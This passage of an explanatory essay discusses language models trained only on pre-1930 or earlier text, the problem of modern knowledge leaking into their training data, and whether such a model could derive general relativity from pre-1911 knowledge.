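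Their first result concerns programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed talkie a few short Python programs and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few, all with single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood the idea of an inverse. The result shows that the model can use a notation absent from its training data, but it is far from an invention.

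The main difficulty is leakage of later knowledge into the training text. Libraries misdate some books, and old books can have new introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a program to detect words and phrases that were too modern and removed the documents that contained them. Even so, an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The current version can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

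Leakage can also come from the tools. Old pages must be digitised, and conventional software makes so many errors that a model learns from the result only 30 per cent as efficiently as from a human transcription. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts. They also used Claude to grade talkie's answers while training talkie to hold a conversation, which they acknowledge inevitably shapes talkie's behaviour in modern ways.

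Researchers test for leakage by measuring the probability a model gives to descriptions of historical events. This probability should fall for events after the cut-off date. For talkie it does, most clearly for events in the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies a similar test to a model called TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and also asks the model direct questions about them. A right answer about an event after 1913 suggests leakage, but a wrong answer proves little, since the model may have been trained on text about the event and failed to recall it.

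A rise in a model's surprise at text from after its cut-off is not conclusive either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model whose training text stops at 1840, and measures its surprise at the official record of each year before and after that date. Surprise rose after 1840, but it also rose for other models of older Chinese, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text. Later years may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the cut-off, such as new names and subjects.

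### Could a model have found relativity?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed the best-known test of this kind. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it artificial general intelligence. In an earlier statement quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented Go, or relativity with the information Einstein had. He thought systems of the time were still far from that.

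The choice of year matters a great deal because a model trained on text up to 1911 would start with most of the ideas behind general relativity. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity bends light. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had developed the theory of curved spaces. The model would also have one good check, because astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and a correct theory of gravity would give the right amount.

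In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind doubts that language models could take the remaining step. He distinguishes induction, which finds patterns in data, from deduction, which derives consequences, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He argues that current models are good at induction, are quickly mastering deduction and lack a mechanism for abduction. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data from which to extract the theory as a pattern.

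The unit distance disproof, which came four months later, weakens the idea that the first two abilities can't produce unexpected results. But it doesn't answer him directly. The model looked for a construction within existing mathematics, where the rules for a valid answer were fixed in advance, while Einstein had to change the assumptions of the theory.

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis is the most direct attempt at such a test so far. Hla trained a model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900, trained it further on physics texts and conversations, and then used reinforcement learning aimed at scientific discovery. A later version, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books and newspapers published before 1905. According to its description, that training text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons but not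 special relativity.

Excluding later knowledge was hard here too. According to Hla's description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the model includes some data from after 1900, and he built a separate one without it. The physics training for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* used texts up to 1905. Those five extra years include Planck's first quantum theory and Lorentz's 1904 equations, which special relativity later adopted with a new interpretation. If a model trained on those texts suggested something close to relativity, it might be repeating Lorentz.

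The questions can also reveal the answer. Someone who asks a model to explain the experiments that puzzled physicists in 1900 has already picked out, from thousands of results, the few that turned out to matter, a choice Einstein had to make himself. An experimenter could use Gowers's idea of measuring difficulty by the length of the hints to report how much the prompt revealed.

*Machina Mirabilis* has not settled the question. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (July 2026) describes it as a recent attempt and treats the answer as unknown. Failure would tell us little about larger models, because GPT-1900 has only 3.3 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion tokens. Talkie is four times as large and had more than ten times as much text, but its best Python program changed only one character. People wrote far less before 1911 than they have since, so a model trained only on text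 from before then may never have enough to reason as well as current models do.

Invented worlds avoid both the shortage of text and much of the leakage. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* proposes giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can find a simple theory that explains what happens. Current models could be tested at full ability, because no book contains the answer. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes a similar approach to physics reasoning, with a procedure fixed in advance, two judges for each answer and a human audit of their verdicts. Such tests can show whether a model follows evidence that conflicts with the physics it learned from people, but they can't reproduce the position of a physicist in 1911, who had to doubt a theory that had worked for two centuries and that colleagues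 accepted.
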